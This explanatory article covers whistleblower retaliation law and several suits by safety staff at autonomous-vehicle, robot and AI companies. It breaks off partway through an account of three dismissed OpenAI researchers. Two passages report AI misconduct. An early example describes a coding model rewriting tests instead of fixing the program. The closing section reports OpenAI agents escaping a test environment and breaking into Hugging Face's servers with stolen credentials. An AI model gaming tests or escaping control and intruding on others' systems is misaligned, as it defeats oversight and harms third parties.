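# Retaliation against engineers who report safety defects in autonomous and AI products

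## What is retaliation for a safety report?

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to a manager, an authority or the public. An employer retaliates when it harms a worker because of such a report, for example by dismissing, demoting or threatening them. *Whistleblower protections*, the US government's guidance page for employers, applies the term "whistleblower" to anyone who reports workplace conditions that they believe to be unsafe or illegal. An email to one's own manager can count as such a report.

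Companies that make self-driving cars, robots and AI models employ people to find out how their products fail. Some of these people say their employers punished them for reporting what they found. Usually, both sides agree that the engineer sent a warning and later lost the job, but disagree about whether the warning was the reason.

### Defects that staff see first

A safety defect is a flaw in a product's design, software, testing or operation that creates an unreasonable risk of harm. The definition is most settled for vehicles. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist across a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. Steering parts that suddenly break qualify, but a broken radio or bad paint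 does not.

In guidance on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) also treated software, including programs, code and data, as vehicle equipment. The agency looks at how often a part has failed when the cause of a problem is unknown. But if the cause of a software hazard is known, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet. An engineer who finds the faulty code has therefore found a defect, even if there has been no crash.

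An alignment failure occurs when an AI model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Whether an alignment failure is also a safety defect depends on the harm it could do.

Outsiders mostly learn of safety defects late. NHTSA's analysts compare owners' complaints with the number of vehicles sold and their years on the road, and open an investigation when they suspect a trend. This method works only for cars already in use and faults that a driver can notice. Manufacturers run their own tests and inspections, and they make most recall decisions before the agency is involved. One commenter on the 2016 guidance warned NHTSA that some automated systems might show no outward sign of a defect, and that two systems might each work but fail to interact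 correctly. A test engineer with the logs can see that a car braked late on a run where nothing was in the way. Someone who evaluates an AI model may work with versions that the company never releases, and see behaviour that it trains away before release.

### Why an unfair dismissal is not enough

In every US state except Montana, employment is at-will by default, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Either the employer or the worker may end the job at any time, for any lawful reason or none. Most other countries require employers to have a cause for firing someone. A contract can change the default, but US companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff.

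An engineer can prove that her performance review was wrong and her dismissal senseless, and still have no claim. She has to show that the employer acted for a reason the law forbids. Courts in many states recognise a general exception for dismissals that violate public policy. Beyond that, private employees in much of the country have to find a statute that fits their case in what NCSL calls a patchwork of federal and state statutes.

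### The four elements, in an invented case

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, also investigates retaliation complaints under 25 statutes. All 25 statutes share four elements, which OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists as protected activity, employer knowledge, adverse action and a nexus, or causal link.

A hypothetical test engineer works at a company that builds self-driving delivery vans. On 2 March she emails her supervisor that the van braked half a second late in 4 of 200 wet-road runs. On 23 March he rates her "below expectations", her first poor review. In June the company dismisses her and eleven others in what it calls a restructuring.

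**Protected activity** is a report or refusal that a given law shields. Under the federal rules for vehicle defects, eCFR's *Procedures for Handling Retaliation Complaints Under Section 31307* (2016), information given to either the employer or the government counts. The engineer's report can qualify even if she is wrong about the brakes. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Moving Ahead for Progress* (2020) requires that she actually believed there was, or was likely to be, a defect, and that a reasonable person with her training and experience could have believed it too. Her report must be specific enough for someone to investigate, though she need not cite any law. An email with run numbers is easily specific enough, but a remark at lunch that the brakes feel off might not be. The company's best reply at this stage would be evidence that she knew the delay came from a wrongly set test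 rig.

OSHA gives its investigators a similar scenario. An employee who compiles complaints about faulty brakes notices that her company has sent only half of them to NHTSA. Her boss says the rest probably stem from driver error. She insists on a correction, and the company fires her. OSHA treats her objection as protected, as long as her belief was reasonable.

**Employer knowledge** means that someone who made or influenced the decision knew of the report, or at least suspected it. This is easy to show for the review, since the supervisor received the email. It is harder to show for the dismissal if a personnel director who never saw the email chose the twelve names. Under the cat's paw theory, which OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* of April 2022 accepts, if the director acted on the recommendation of a supervisor who knew of the report and was motivated by it, the supervisor's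 knowledge and motive count as the director's. If she picked the names by performance rating, the engineer will argue that the rating served as the recommendation. Knowledge can also be inferred, and OSHA's example is a complaint about the only lathe in a plant that has one lathe operator.

**Adverse action** covers anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Dismissal clearly qualifies, even if the company calls it "restructuring", because OSHA's list includes layoffs. It is less clear whether her review qualifies. It probably does if it cost her a bonus or put her on the layoff list, but a lukewarm review with no consequences may not. Investigators can ask her coworkers whether such a review would have discouraged them from reporting.

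**The causal link** is the most disputed part of a case like this. Few managers write down that they are dismissing someone for an email about brakes, so the evidence is usually circumstantial. Investigators look first at timing. Three weeks between the email and the review is short, and under the federal rules close timing can be enough to start an investigation. It will not necessarily win the case, and the three months before the dismissal are weaker evidence. Investigators then check the employer's explanation against the records.

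| What an investigator checks | Answer that helps the engineer | Answer that helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | Good until the email | The same criticism appears in last year's review |
| Origin of the restructuring | No document predates the email | A January budget paper already lists her post |
| Other staff | Colleagues with equal ratings kept their jobs | The whole wet-road team went, including people who reported nothing |
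| The stated reason | First performance, later budget | One reason throughout, and the documents fit it |
| The supervisor's manner | He mocked the email in a team chat | He thanked her and ordered more tests |

### How much of a cause the report must be

Statutes differ on how strong the link between the report and the employer's action has to be, and the difference can decide a case. Under the contributing-factor standard, which the vehicle-defect law uses, the worker need only show that the report played some part in the employer's action. To escape liability, the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. OSHA explains "clear and convincing" as "highly probable or reasonably certain".

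Two other standards are harder for the worker to meet. Under but-for causation, she must show that she would have kept her job if she had never sent the email, though the email need not have been the only reason she lost it. The intermediate standard, motivating factor, requires her to show that the email was a substantial factor, and the employer can respond by showing that it would more likely than not have acted anyway.

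Suppose a judge concludes from the evidence that the report played a substantial part, but that there is a 60 per cent chance the company would have cut her post anyway. (The number is for illustration; the law attaches no percentage to "clear and convincing".) She loses under both but-for causation and the motivating-factor standard, because 60 per cent is more likely than not. She wins under the contributing-factor standard, because 60 per cent is well short of highly probable.

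She does not have to prove malice either. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the bank dismissed a research strategist soon after he told his supervisor that its traders were pressing him to skew his reports. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected an appeals court's ruling that he had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like animus. The case arose under a securities law, but the vehicle-defect law uses the same contributing-factor standard. The van engineer's supervisor may like her and sincerely think that people who delay launches are poor performers, but his goodwill is not a defence if the email lowered her rating and the rating put her on the list.

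UBS objected that innocent employers would be held liable for legitimate decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the same-action defence already protects them, because an employer avoids liability if it shows that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. In the invented case, this employee would be a colleague on the same project who had the same record but sent no email. If he also lost his job in June, the company has a strong defence.

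### Quieter forms, and warnings that go unanswered

Employers can retaliate in many ways that, unlike dismissal and demotion, leave no dated record. OSHA lists exclusion from important meetings, isolation, mockery and false accusations of poor performance as possible adverse actions, and says they may be hard to recognise. A transfer can also be an adverse action if the new post means lower pay, a longer commute, duller work or fewer chances of promotion. So can blacklisting, which includes speaking badly of a former worker to the next employer. If conditions become so bad that a reasonable person would feel compelled to resign, OSHA may treat the resignation as a dismissal. Several acts that are each too minor to count as adverse actions can together create a hostile work environment.

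These forms are harder to prove because each can have an innocent explanation, since meetings become less frequent and projects move for many reasons. *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation*, an article by McCormack Law Firm, which has no part in the case, describes a lawsuit against the robot maker Figure AI. A former safety engineer alleges that his regular meetings with the chief executive went from weekly to quarterly before the company fired him. According to the article, Figure AI denies the allegations and says he performed poorly.

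Ignoring a warning is not in itself retaliation. If the supervisor never answers the email about the brakes, and the engineer keeps her job, her pay and her place in the meetings, she has no retaliation claim, however dangerous the van is. The company may be breaking its own duty to report defects, but that is a separate wrong with a separate remedy. A company can also fix the brakes at once and still punish the engineer who reported the problem. Whether the hazard was real, whether managers acted on it and whether they punished the engineer are separate questions.

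### Allegation, settlement, finding and judgment

When OSHA receives a complaint, it first checks only whether the employee's allegations, *if true*, would raise an inference of retaliation. A court that declines to dismiss a lawsuit at the start is usually making a similar check. A decision to let a case proceed is therefore little evidence of who is right.

A settlement ends the dispute without establishing whether the employer retaliated. OSHA's *Settling a Whistleblower Case* explains that the agency approves a settlement only if both sides enter it knowingly and voluntarily and the worker gets appropriate relief. But the National Law Review notes that settlements commonly state that the employer admits no liability. An employer may pay because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more.

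An agency finding carries more weight because an investigator has gathered evidence and considered both sides, but it is still provisional. OSHA needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that retaliation occurred, a somewhat lower standard than the balance of probabilities used at a hearing, and it does not have to resolve every conflict between witnesses. In vehicle-defect cases, if either side objects within 30 days, an administrative law judge hears the case from the beginning. Otherwise, the finding becomes final.

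Under some other laws, the government has to go to court to enforce its findings. OSHA concluded that an Austin car dealer had illegally fired a worker less than an hour after the worker emailed colleagues about a coronavirus risk. The Department of Labor then had to sue for the worker's reinstatement and lost wages (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor sues Austin luxury car dealer that retaliated*, 2021).

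OSHA rarely finds in the worker's favor. In fiscal 2023, it closed 3,649 complaints. It found merit in 23, recorded settlements in 868 and dismissed 2,154; workers withdrew 562 and took the remaining 42 to federal court. Under the vehicle-defect law, it closed 33 complaints in the six years from 2018 and found merit in none, though eight settled. These figures do not measure how many complaints were true, because strong cases may settle before OSHA rules and the agency also dismisses complaints that are late or fall outside the statute.

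A judgment follows a hearing at which each side can challenge the other's evidence, and the worker must prove that the report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. A judgment is the firmest of the four, but an appeal can overturn it. The strategist in the UBS case won a jury verdict, lost it on appeal, and then won in the U.S. Supreme Court, which sent the case back to the lower court.

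## What happened to people who reported defects in autonomous vehicles and robots?

Since November 2025, at least four people who worked on self-driving cars, humanoid robots, air taxis or drones in the United States have sued their former employers, saying they lost their jobs for reporting hazards. None of the four suits had led to a publicly reported judgment by December 2026, so the workers' claims remain allegations. A fifth worker, who leaked Tesla's files from Norway, has won in court.

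| Worker | Job | Employer | What the worker reported | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javier Medrano | Manager of test drivers, Houston | Tesla | One manager for 38 drivers, day and night | Suit of July 2026, no reported judgment |
| Robert Gruendel | Head of product safety | Figure AI | A robot strong enough to fracture a skull | Suit of November 2025, no reported judgment |
| Lukasz Krupski | Service technician, Norway | Tesla | Faults in braking and driver-assistance software | Two wins, dispute still open in March 2026 |
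| Briahna O'Neill | Software manager | Wisk Aero | Pressure to cut tests of flight software | Suit of 2026, no reported judgment |
| A former drone pilot | Drone pilot and robotics operator | Amazon | Safety and regulatory problems in an AI-training programme | Suit reported in April 2026, no reported judgment |

### Medrano and the Houston test fleet

Javier Medrano managed the people who tested Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software on Houston streets. Each car carried a safety operator, who took over when the software made a mistake. According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, these operators belonged to a "Rodeo Team" that produced training data by deliberately getting the cars into dangerous situations and intervening at the last possible moment. Medrano audited video clips, rode with the operators every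 week and took their emergency calls.

CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026) and some other reports call the cars robotaxis, which is a little misleading. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, the supervisor worked there before Tesla launched its driverless service in the city, so the cars in his complaint had people on board to supervise them.

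Medrano reported a shortage of managers as a hazard. He says that Tesla's Autopilot director, Pete Scheutzow, had set a baseline of one manager for every 15 operators. The Houston fleet then grew to 38 operators on three shifts around the clock, and Medrano was still the only manager. He says other test cities had several safety leads.

Whether Tesla broke its own rule depends partly on how the rule counts people. If the 38 operators were spread evenly over three shifts, about 13 would work each shift, which is within the baseline if every shift has its own manager. Medrano complained that one person was responsible for all three shifts. The wording of the rule would help settle this, if a written version exists.

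He says he raised the staffing problem in February 2025 and got a performance ultimatum in reply. In March he sent what he calls an S.O.S., asking for time off. Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* describes a conversation in which he warned Scheutzow that the workload could leave him "not sleeping or eating correctly". Scheutzow allegedly answered, "I don't get the impression you're drowning."

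At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March, one of the test cars was in a collision. Electrek reported that the car hit a member of the public, but according to BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, another vehicle sideswiped it. Medrano says he took the operator's call "while physically asleep" and gave her unsafe guidance. She stayed at the scene for about an hour, and a stranger who seemed impaired approached her. The next day, Medrano told human resources that he had no memory of the call. He says a representative advised him to put his phone on Do Not Disturb.

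Medrano then tried to escalate the matter formally, according to Engadget. Tesla dismissed him on 1 May 2025, about a month after the collision and less than three months after he first raised the staffing problem. He also lost a stock award that was due to vest within days. Tesla has not commented publicly, so the only account of its reasons comes from Medrano, who says Scheutzow blamed him for not delegating. He told The Independent that he had nobody to delegate to.

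Medrano's own account contains Tesla's best defence. He gave a driver unsafe instructions after a crash, and a company might dismiss any manager for that, even one who had never complained. Medrano answers that the understaffing he had been reporting caused the mistake. The February ultimatum may matter more than the crash because it came earlier. If messages show that it followed his warning within days, and that nobody had criticised his work before, it would be hard to blame the whole dispute on the phone call after the crash.

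Tesla could also argue that Medrano never made a safety report. He seems to have said both that he could not sleep, which may have been a request for time off, and that one person could not safely supervise 38 test drivers, which describes a hazard to the public. The exact words he used in February and March will therefore matter.

After dismissing him, Tesla promoted one of his subordinates into the job and brought in two more team leads from Dallas. Electrek sees this as the help he had been asking for. These changes support his claim that the work was too much for one person, but they are weak evidence about why Tesla dismissed him. The promotion also slightly helps Tesla's case, since it suggests he could have delegated to someone.

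Medrano wrote the complaint without a lawyer and filed it in federal court in Houston. He alleges unlawful retaliation and wants his job back, lost pay, the stock award and damages for distress. The court scheduled a pretrial conference for 19 November 2026, according to BGR. Medrano now works for a rival electric carmaker.

### Gruendel and the humanoid robot

Robert Gruendel joined Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, as head of product safety in the autumn of 2024. He had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, some of it at Amazon. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* recounts his legal complaint. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no risk assessment. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor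 whose experience was in chip manufacturing.

At first, the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety roadmap, but they also told him that they disliked written product requirements. This is a serious problem for a safety engineer, who needs written limits to judge test results. For example, if a requirement sets the maximum force with which an arm may strike a person, a test can show that the robot exceeds it.

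Early in 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a second roadmap and called a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. Gruendel sent a shorter version and says he got no answer.

In July he measured how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. He reports a force twenty times the threshold of pain and, by his calculation, more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. The risk also depends on how often the robot might strike someone, which is why his other complaints matter. *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), a blog's summary of the filing, lists staff standing close to the robots without the required barriers or training, and without reliable emergency stops. One malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep. Another came within two feet of kicking a person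 in the head.

Gruendel says he wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury", and that Adcock ignored the message. He then urged Edelberg to move staff away from the machines. He also pressed for an emergency-stop button, which the company allegedly began work on and then largely abandoned. He says the company removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

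Gruendel also alleges that, in the month the funding round closed, management "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors, as Ngo reported in *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (2025). He warned his superiors that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent". If it misled the investors, that would be wrong even if the robot were harmless. Figure AI announced the round, worth more than $1 billion, on 16 September 2025, two weeks after it dismissed him. Rounds can close before companies announce them, so the dates do not contradict him, but he will need documents that show when the investors committed their money and when the plan changed. A company can also cut back a plan for honest reasons.

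Figure AI dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) says the dismissal came days after he raised safety concerns. That is true of his last complaints, but he had been raising concerns for almost eleven months. Figure AI can argue that it tolerated his criticism all that time and even gave him a raise. Gruendel can reply that the company stopped tolerating his warnings when they moved from missing procedures to fractured skulls and possible fraud.

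Gruendel's best evidence is a raise of $10,000 a year. He says a vice president told him about it the day after the impact tests and praised his "continued growth and impact". The same vice president dismissed him five weeks later. Gruendel says the company's reason at the time was a "change in business direction". After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that he had been "terminated for poor performance" and called his allegations falsehoods.

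Investigators look for this kind of shift in an employer's explanation. The shift may be innocent, because managers often give a gentle reason for a dismissal to avoid an argument. But Figure AI would still have to explain what went wrong with his work between the favourable review on 29 July and 2 September. The company might say that the executive who praised him, the vice president of growth, was poorly placed to judge safety engineering.

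Figure AI may also use a LinkedIn post against Gruendel. On 30 June 2025, he wrote that the company's approach "consistently prioritizes the highest risks". The post was about the robot's battery, and employees do praise their employers in public, but it is still awkward for him because, by his own account, he had already been warning managers for months.

Gruendel sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The law firm DDG notes that he relies on California statutes protecting workers who report suspected legal violations or complain about working conditions. He is seeking a jury trial, lost wages and punitive damages. His lawyer, Robert Ottinger, said the case could be one of the first about the safety of humanoid robots.

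The Figure 02, the robot at the centre of the case, is already obsolete. Figure AI introduced the Figure 03, which has softer materials, in October 2025. In September 2026 the company melted down most of its Figure 02s, reportedly to protect details of the hardware. The July test data will therefore be hard to reproduce, and they do not measure how hard the Figure 03 can hit.

### Krupski and the Tesla files

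Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla service technician in Norway, says he first raised his concerns inside the company and was ignored. CarExpert reported that he then went to data protection authorities and gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt more than 100 gigabytes of internal data. The leak became public in May 2023.

The files included customers' complaints about Tesla's braking and self-driving software. Krupski also said Tesla employees had told him about phantom braking, in which a car brakes suddenly with nothing in front of it. He told the BBC, in an interview republished by Class FM as *Ex-Tesla employee casts doubt on car safety*, that he believed the technology was not safe enough for public roads. Tesla did not respond to the BBC's questions. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had written that Saturday, "Tesla has by far the best real-world AI".

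Unlike Medrano's and Gruendel's evidence, much of Krupski's came from other people. Customers wrote the complaints for their own reasons, before anyone was arguing about his job, so it is hard to dismiss the hazard as a disgruntled employee's invention. But the complaints do not show how often the cars brake wrongly.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, recorded in March 2026 that Krupski had won two legal cases and that the dispute was continuing. His is the only one of the five accounts that includes a legal win. AIWI asked the whistleblowers on its list to review their entries but did not contact the companies, so Tesla's side is missing. A court can also rule on how an employer treated a worker without deciding whether the cars are defective. Employers in Norway need an objective reason to dismiss anyone, so a win there would not show how an American court would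 rule on the same facts.

AIWI also lists the recall of two million vehicles among the outcomes of his case. The leak may have added to the pressure on Tesla, but the recall coming later doesn't prove that the leak caused it, because manufacturers and regulators have their own crash reports and test data to act on.

### Two suits over aircraft

Briahna O'Neill was a software manager at Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi. She alleges that executives wanted to reduce testing of flight-critical software to meet deadlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires these tests. O'Neill says Wisk fired her after she raised concerns, and she has sued in Santa Clara, California. The OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard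 because nobody has reported an accident.

O'Neill's allegation may be easier to check than the two above because it concerns tests that an outside regulator requires, and there should be records of which ones Wisk ran. Medrano relies on a staffing ratio that Tesla set for itself, and Gruendel on safety plans that he mostly wrote. But executives can press for less testing without any test being skipped, and a company can ask the regulator to accept a different way of meeting a requirement. O'Neill's emails would have to show whether the executives wanted to skip required tests or propose an alternative.

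Less is known about the Amazon case. *Amazon Fired Drone Pilot Who Voiced Safety Issues, Suit Says* (Adlin, 2026) reports that a former drone pilot and robotics operator sued the company in Washington state. He says Amazon fired him for raising safety and regulatory concerns about what he calls a "clandestine" programme to train AI for drones. The accusation of secrecy would need separate proof. A programme can be confidential for commercial reasons and still comply with every aviation rule.

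### What the cases have in common

Medrano, Gruendel and O'Neill mostly complained about test driver supervision, risk assessment and software testing, which are supposed to catch faults. A car owner can report that the brakes failed, but would not know that a test manager in Houston was asleep.

All three also describe pressure to move quickly. O'Neill blames deadlines. Gruendel blames the push into homes and the wish to impress investors, and says a vice president refused to follow his safety rules because the chief executive "would shoot us if we did it". In Medrano's case, the pressure came from the fleet's rapid growth. Electrek describes the fleet's work as groundwork for the Houston robotaxi, but that launched about a year after his dismissal, so his case is less closely tied to a launch date than the other two.

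Pressure to meet launch dates and satisfy investors gives managers a motive to resent a defect report, because fixing the problem takes time. But this pressure is weak evidence of retaliation, because nearly every company that builds robots or self-driving cars faces it, including those that treat their safety staff well. A message in which a manager complains that a particular report is delaying a particular launch would be much better evidence.

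The stated reasons for dismissal are also similar. Medrano says Tesla criticized how he delegated work, and Figure AI now says Gruendel performed poorly. Poor performance may be the true reason, but safety staff's performance is hard to separate from their reporting. A head of product safety is paid to find hazards and object to them. If his managers think he objects too often, or about the wrong things, they can call that poor performance while he calls the dismissal retaliation, and both may be referring to the same emails.

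This makes the same-action defence hard to apply, because the defence compares the worker with an identical one who made no report. That colleague is easy to imagine for a salesperson, but reporting hazards is part of a head of safety's job, so one who reported none would either have a very safe product or be doing the job badly. The comparison works better if the employer can point to something other than the warnings, such as missed deadlines or badly run tests. Figure AI has not publicly given any such example.

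Most of the workers first reported the defects to their own managers. In AIWI's six published cases with named whistleblowers, most also went to their companies first and to regulators later. The companies could therefore respond before anyone else heard of the problem, and their replies to those first reports should still be in their records.

### What the filings cannot establish

A legal complaint is the plaintiff's account, written to win the case, so it includes the messages that help the plaintiff and can leave out the rest. This is true however many news stories cover the case. The reports about Medrano draw largely on his filing and on what he told The Independent, so they are close to a single source. They also differ on when he took charge of the Houston team. Electrek reported that he became the sole manager there by mid-2024, while Engadget reported that he began managing the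 team in October of that year.

Evidence that a product is dangerous does not prove retaliation either. Engadget notes that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's self-driving technology, and that people who label the cars' video for Tesla told Reuters they regularly see the software fail at basic driving tasks. If the labelers are right, Medrano had good reason to worry about tired supervisors, but that would not show that Tesla fired him for saying so.

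The American suits describe a collision and some near misses, but no death like the one that followed a warning inside Uber in 2018. No crash investigator has therefore had a reason to collect the evidence independently, and the employers hold most of it for now. In the Tesla case, the most useful records would be the staffing rule, Medrano's messages from February 2025 and any record of when the company decided to dismiss him. In the Figure AI case, they would be the impact-test data, the successive versions of the safety plan and any criticism of Gruendel's work from before his warnings. Plaintiffs can usually demand such documents once a suit gets past its early stages, but the public may never see them if the parties settle first.

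## What happened to people who reported risks at AI model companies?

Since 2024, at least six people at OpenAI and xAI have lost their jobs after warning about risks or sharing information with outside safety researchers. Only one, Devin Kim, has publicly sued, and no ruling in his case had become public by December 2026. The evidence in the other disputes is mostly interviews, social media posts and short company statements, and there is even less of it than in the vehicle and robot cases. Two earlier cases, at Google and Microsoft, had different outcomes.

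| Worker | Job | Risk raised | Whom the worker told | What happened | Employer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Kim | Led research tooling, xAI | Racial bias and weapons advice from a chatbot | Supervisors | Lost his job, September 2025 | None reported |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Vice president, OpenAI | Sexual content in ChatGPT | People inside the company | Lost her job, January 2026 | Sex discrimination |
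| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Theft of AI models by foreign spies | Managers and board members | Lost his job, April 2024 | Leaking |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Safety researchers, OpenAI | Disputed | Outside safety researchers | Lost their jobs, around 1 October 2026 | Mishandling information |
| Timnit Gebru | Research manager, Google | Harms of large language models | Managers, then the public | Left, December 2020 | She resigned |
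| Shane Jones | Engineer, Microsoft | Violent and sexual AI images | Microsoft, then regulators | Kept his job | Offered internal channels |

### Kim and the Grok presentation

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an early hire in 2024. He says he asked its executives about their approach to safety before he took the job. The company promoted him within months, and he later led research tooling for its chatbot, Grok.

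Kim says he found during one project that Grok favoured some racial groups and discriminated against others. He described this to his supervisors in several reports, according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026). He was also concerned that Grok could guide users in making bombs or biological weapons. His supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly replied, "AI will kill us all anyway."

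Kim planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba met him before the presentation and fired him without a clear explanation. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid safety tests the European Union required for the model Grok Code 1, and that Ba would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse.

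The timing looks bad for xAI. But Kim says he had complained repeatedly, so he has to explain why Ba acted in September rather than earlier. The presentation is the obvious explanation, because it would have taken his findings past Ba to the rest of the leadership. Calendar entries and messages could show when Ba learned of it. If Ba had decided to dismiss Kim before anyone scheduled the presentation, the timing would be weak evidence of retaliation.

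According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba flouted Musk's directives. This lets Kim present his warnings as support for company policy. xAI may also respond by blaming Ba, who left in February 2026, though an employer is usually responsible for what its managers did while they worked there.

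Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, immediately responded to reporters' questions about the suit. If Ba gave no clear reason, Kim cannot point to a change in the company's explanation, which is an advantage Robert Gruendel has in the Figure AI case. But xAI would then have to give its reason for the first time in court, and a judge may ask why nobody wrote it down in September 2025.

In early 2026, there was an uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others in pictures. Kim's lawyers say this proved his concerns "remarkably prescient". That is a bit generous, because the warnings described in press reports were about bias and weapons, not sexual images. But the scandal does support his broader claim that Grok needed stronger safeguards.

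Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. He filed in the Superior Court in Santa Clara County, California, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. He alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge, and seeks damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law. A week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had announced him as its president. xAI may argue that he now has a professional interest in publicising the dangers of AI, but he would have made the reports to his supervisors long before he had that job.

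### Beiermeister and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" allowing sexual content. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it inside the company. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, less than three months after the announcement. Landymore notes in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

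The Wall Street Journal broke the story, partly from anonymous sources. According to Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told its safety VP that it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had "made valuable contributions" and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

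If the accusation is true, OpenAI has a strong same-action defence. The most useful evidence would be the date of the colleague's complaint and the record of the investigation. A complaint from before October 2025 would be hard to explain as a response to her objections. One that surfaced only after she objected would be more suspicious, though it could still be genuine.

Beiermeister opposed adult mode, and OpenAI's advisory council on well-being also reportedly asked the company to reconsider it. In March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely after pushback from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment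 first.

The reversal suggests that her objection was reasonable, but it does little to explain why she lost her job. It may even help OpenAI if other employees opposed adult mode just as firmly and kept their jobs, because the company can cite them as evidence that it did not punish opposition. Beiermeister could answer that a vice president's opposition was a bigger obstacle to the launch than anyone else's. No lawsuit by her had become public by December 2026.

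### Aschenbrenner's memo and the leaked document

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He shared the memo with colleagues and some managers, and after a security incident he sent it to members of the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

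The detailed account comes from Aschenbrenner himself, as the blogger Zvi also cautions in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning over the memo. When OpenAI later fired him, it accused him of leaking. He says the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed the sensitive parts and that colleagues often shared documents this way. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it fired him rather than warning him again.

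OpenAI says it dismissed him for leaking, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. The company also disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo affected his punishment. Under the contributing-factor standard, the remark he describes would be strong evidence, because it would mean the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired him for the document alone. But the only public evidence of the remark is his own account, which he has not tested in court.

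His interview appeared in the same month as an open letter in which current and former AI company staff asked for a right to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in 2026 over information they had shared. In July a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. METR published its report in late August, and OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a month later.

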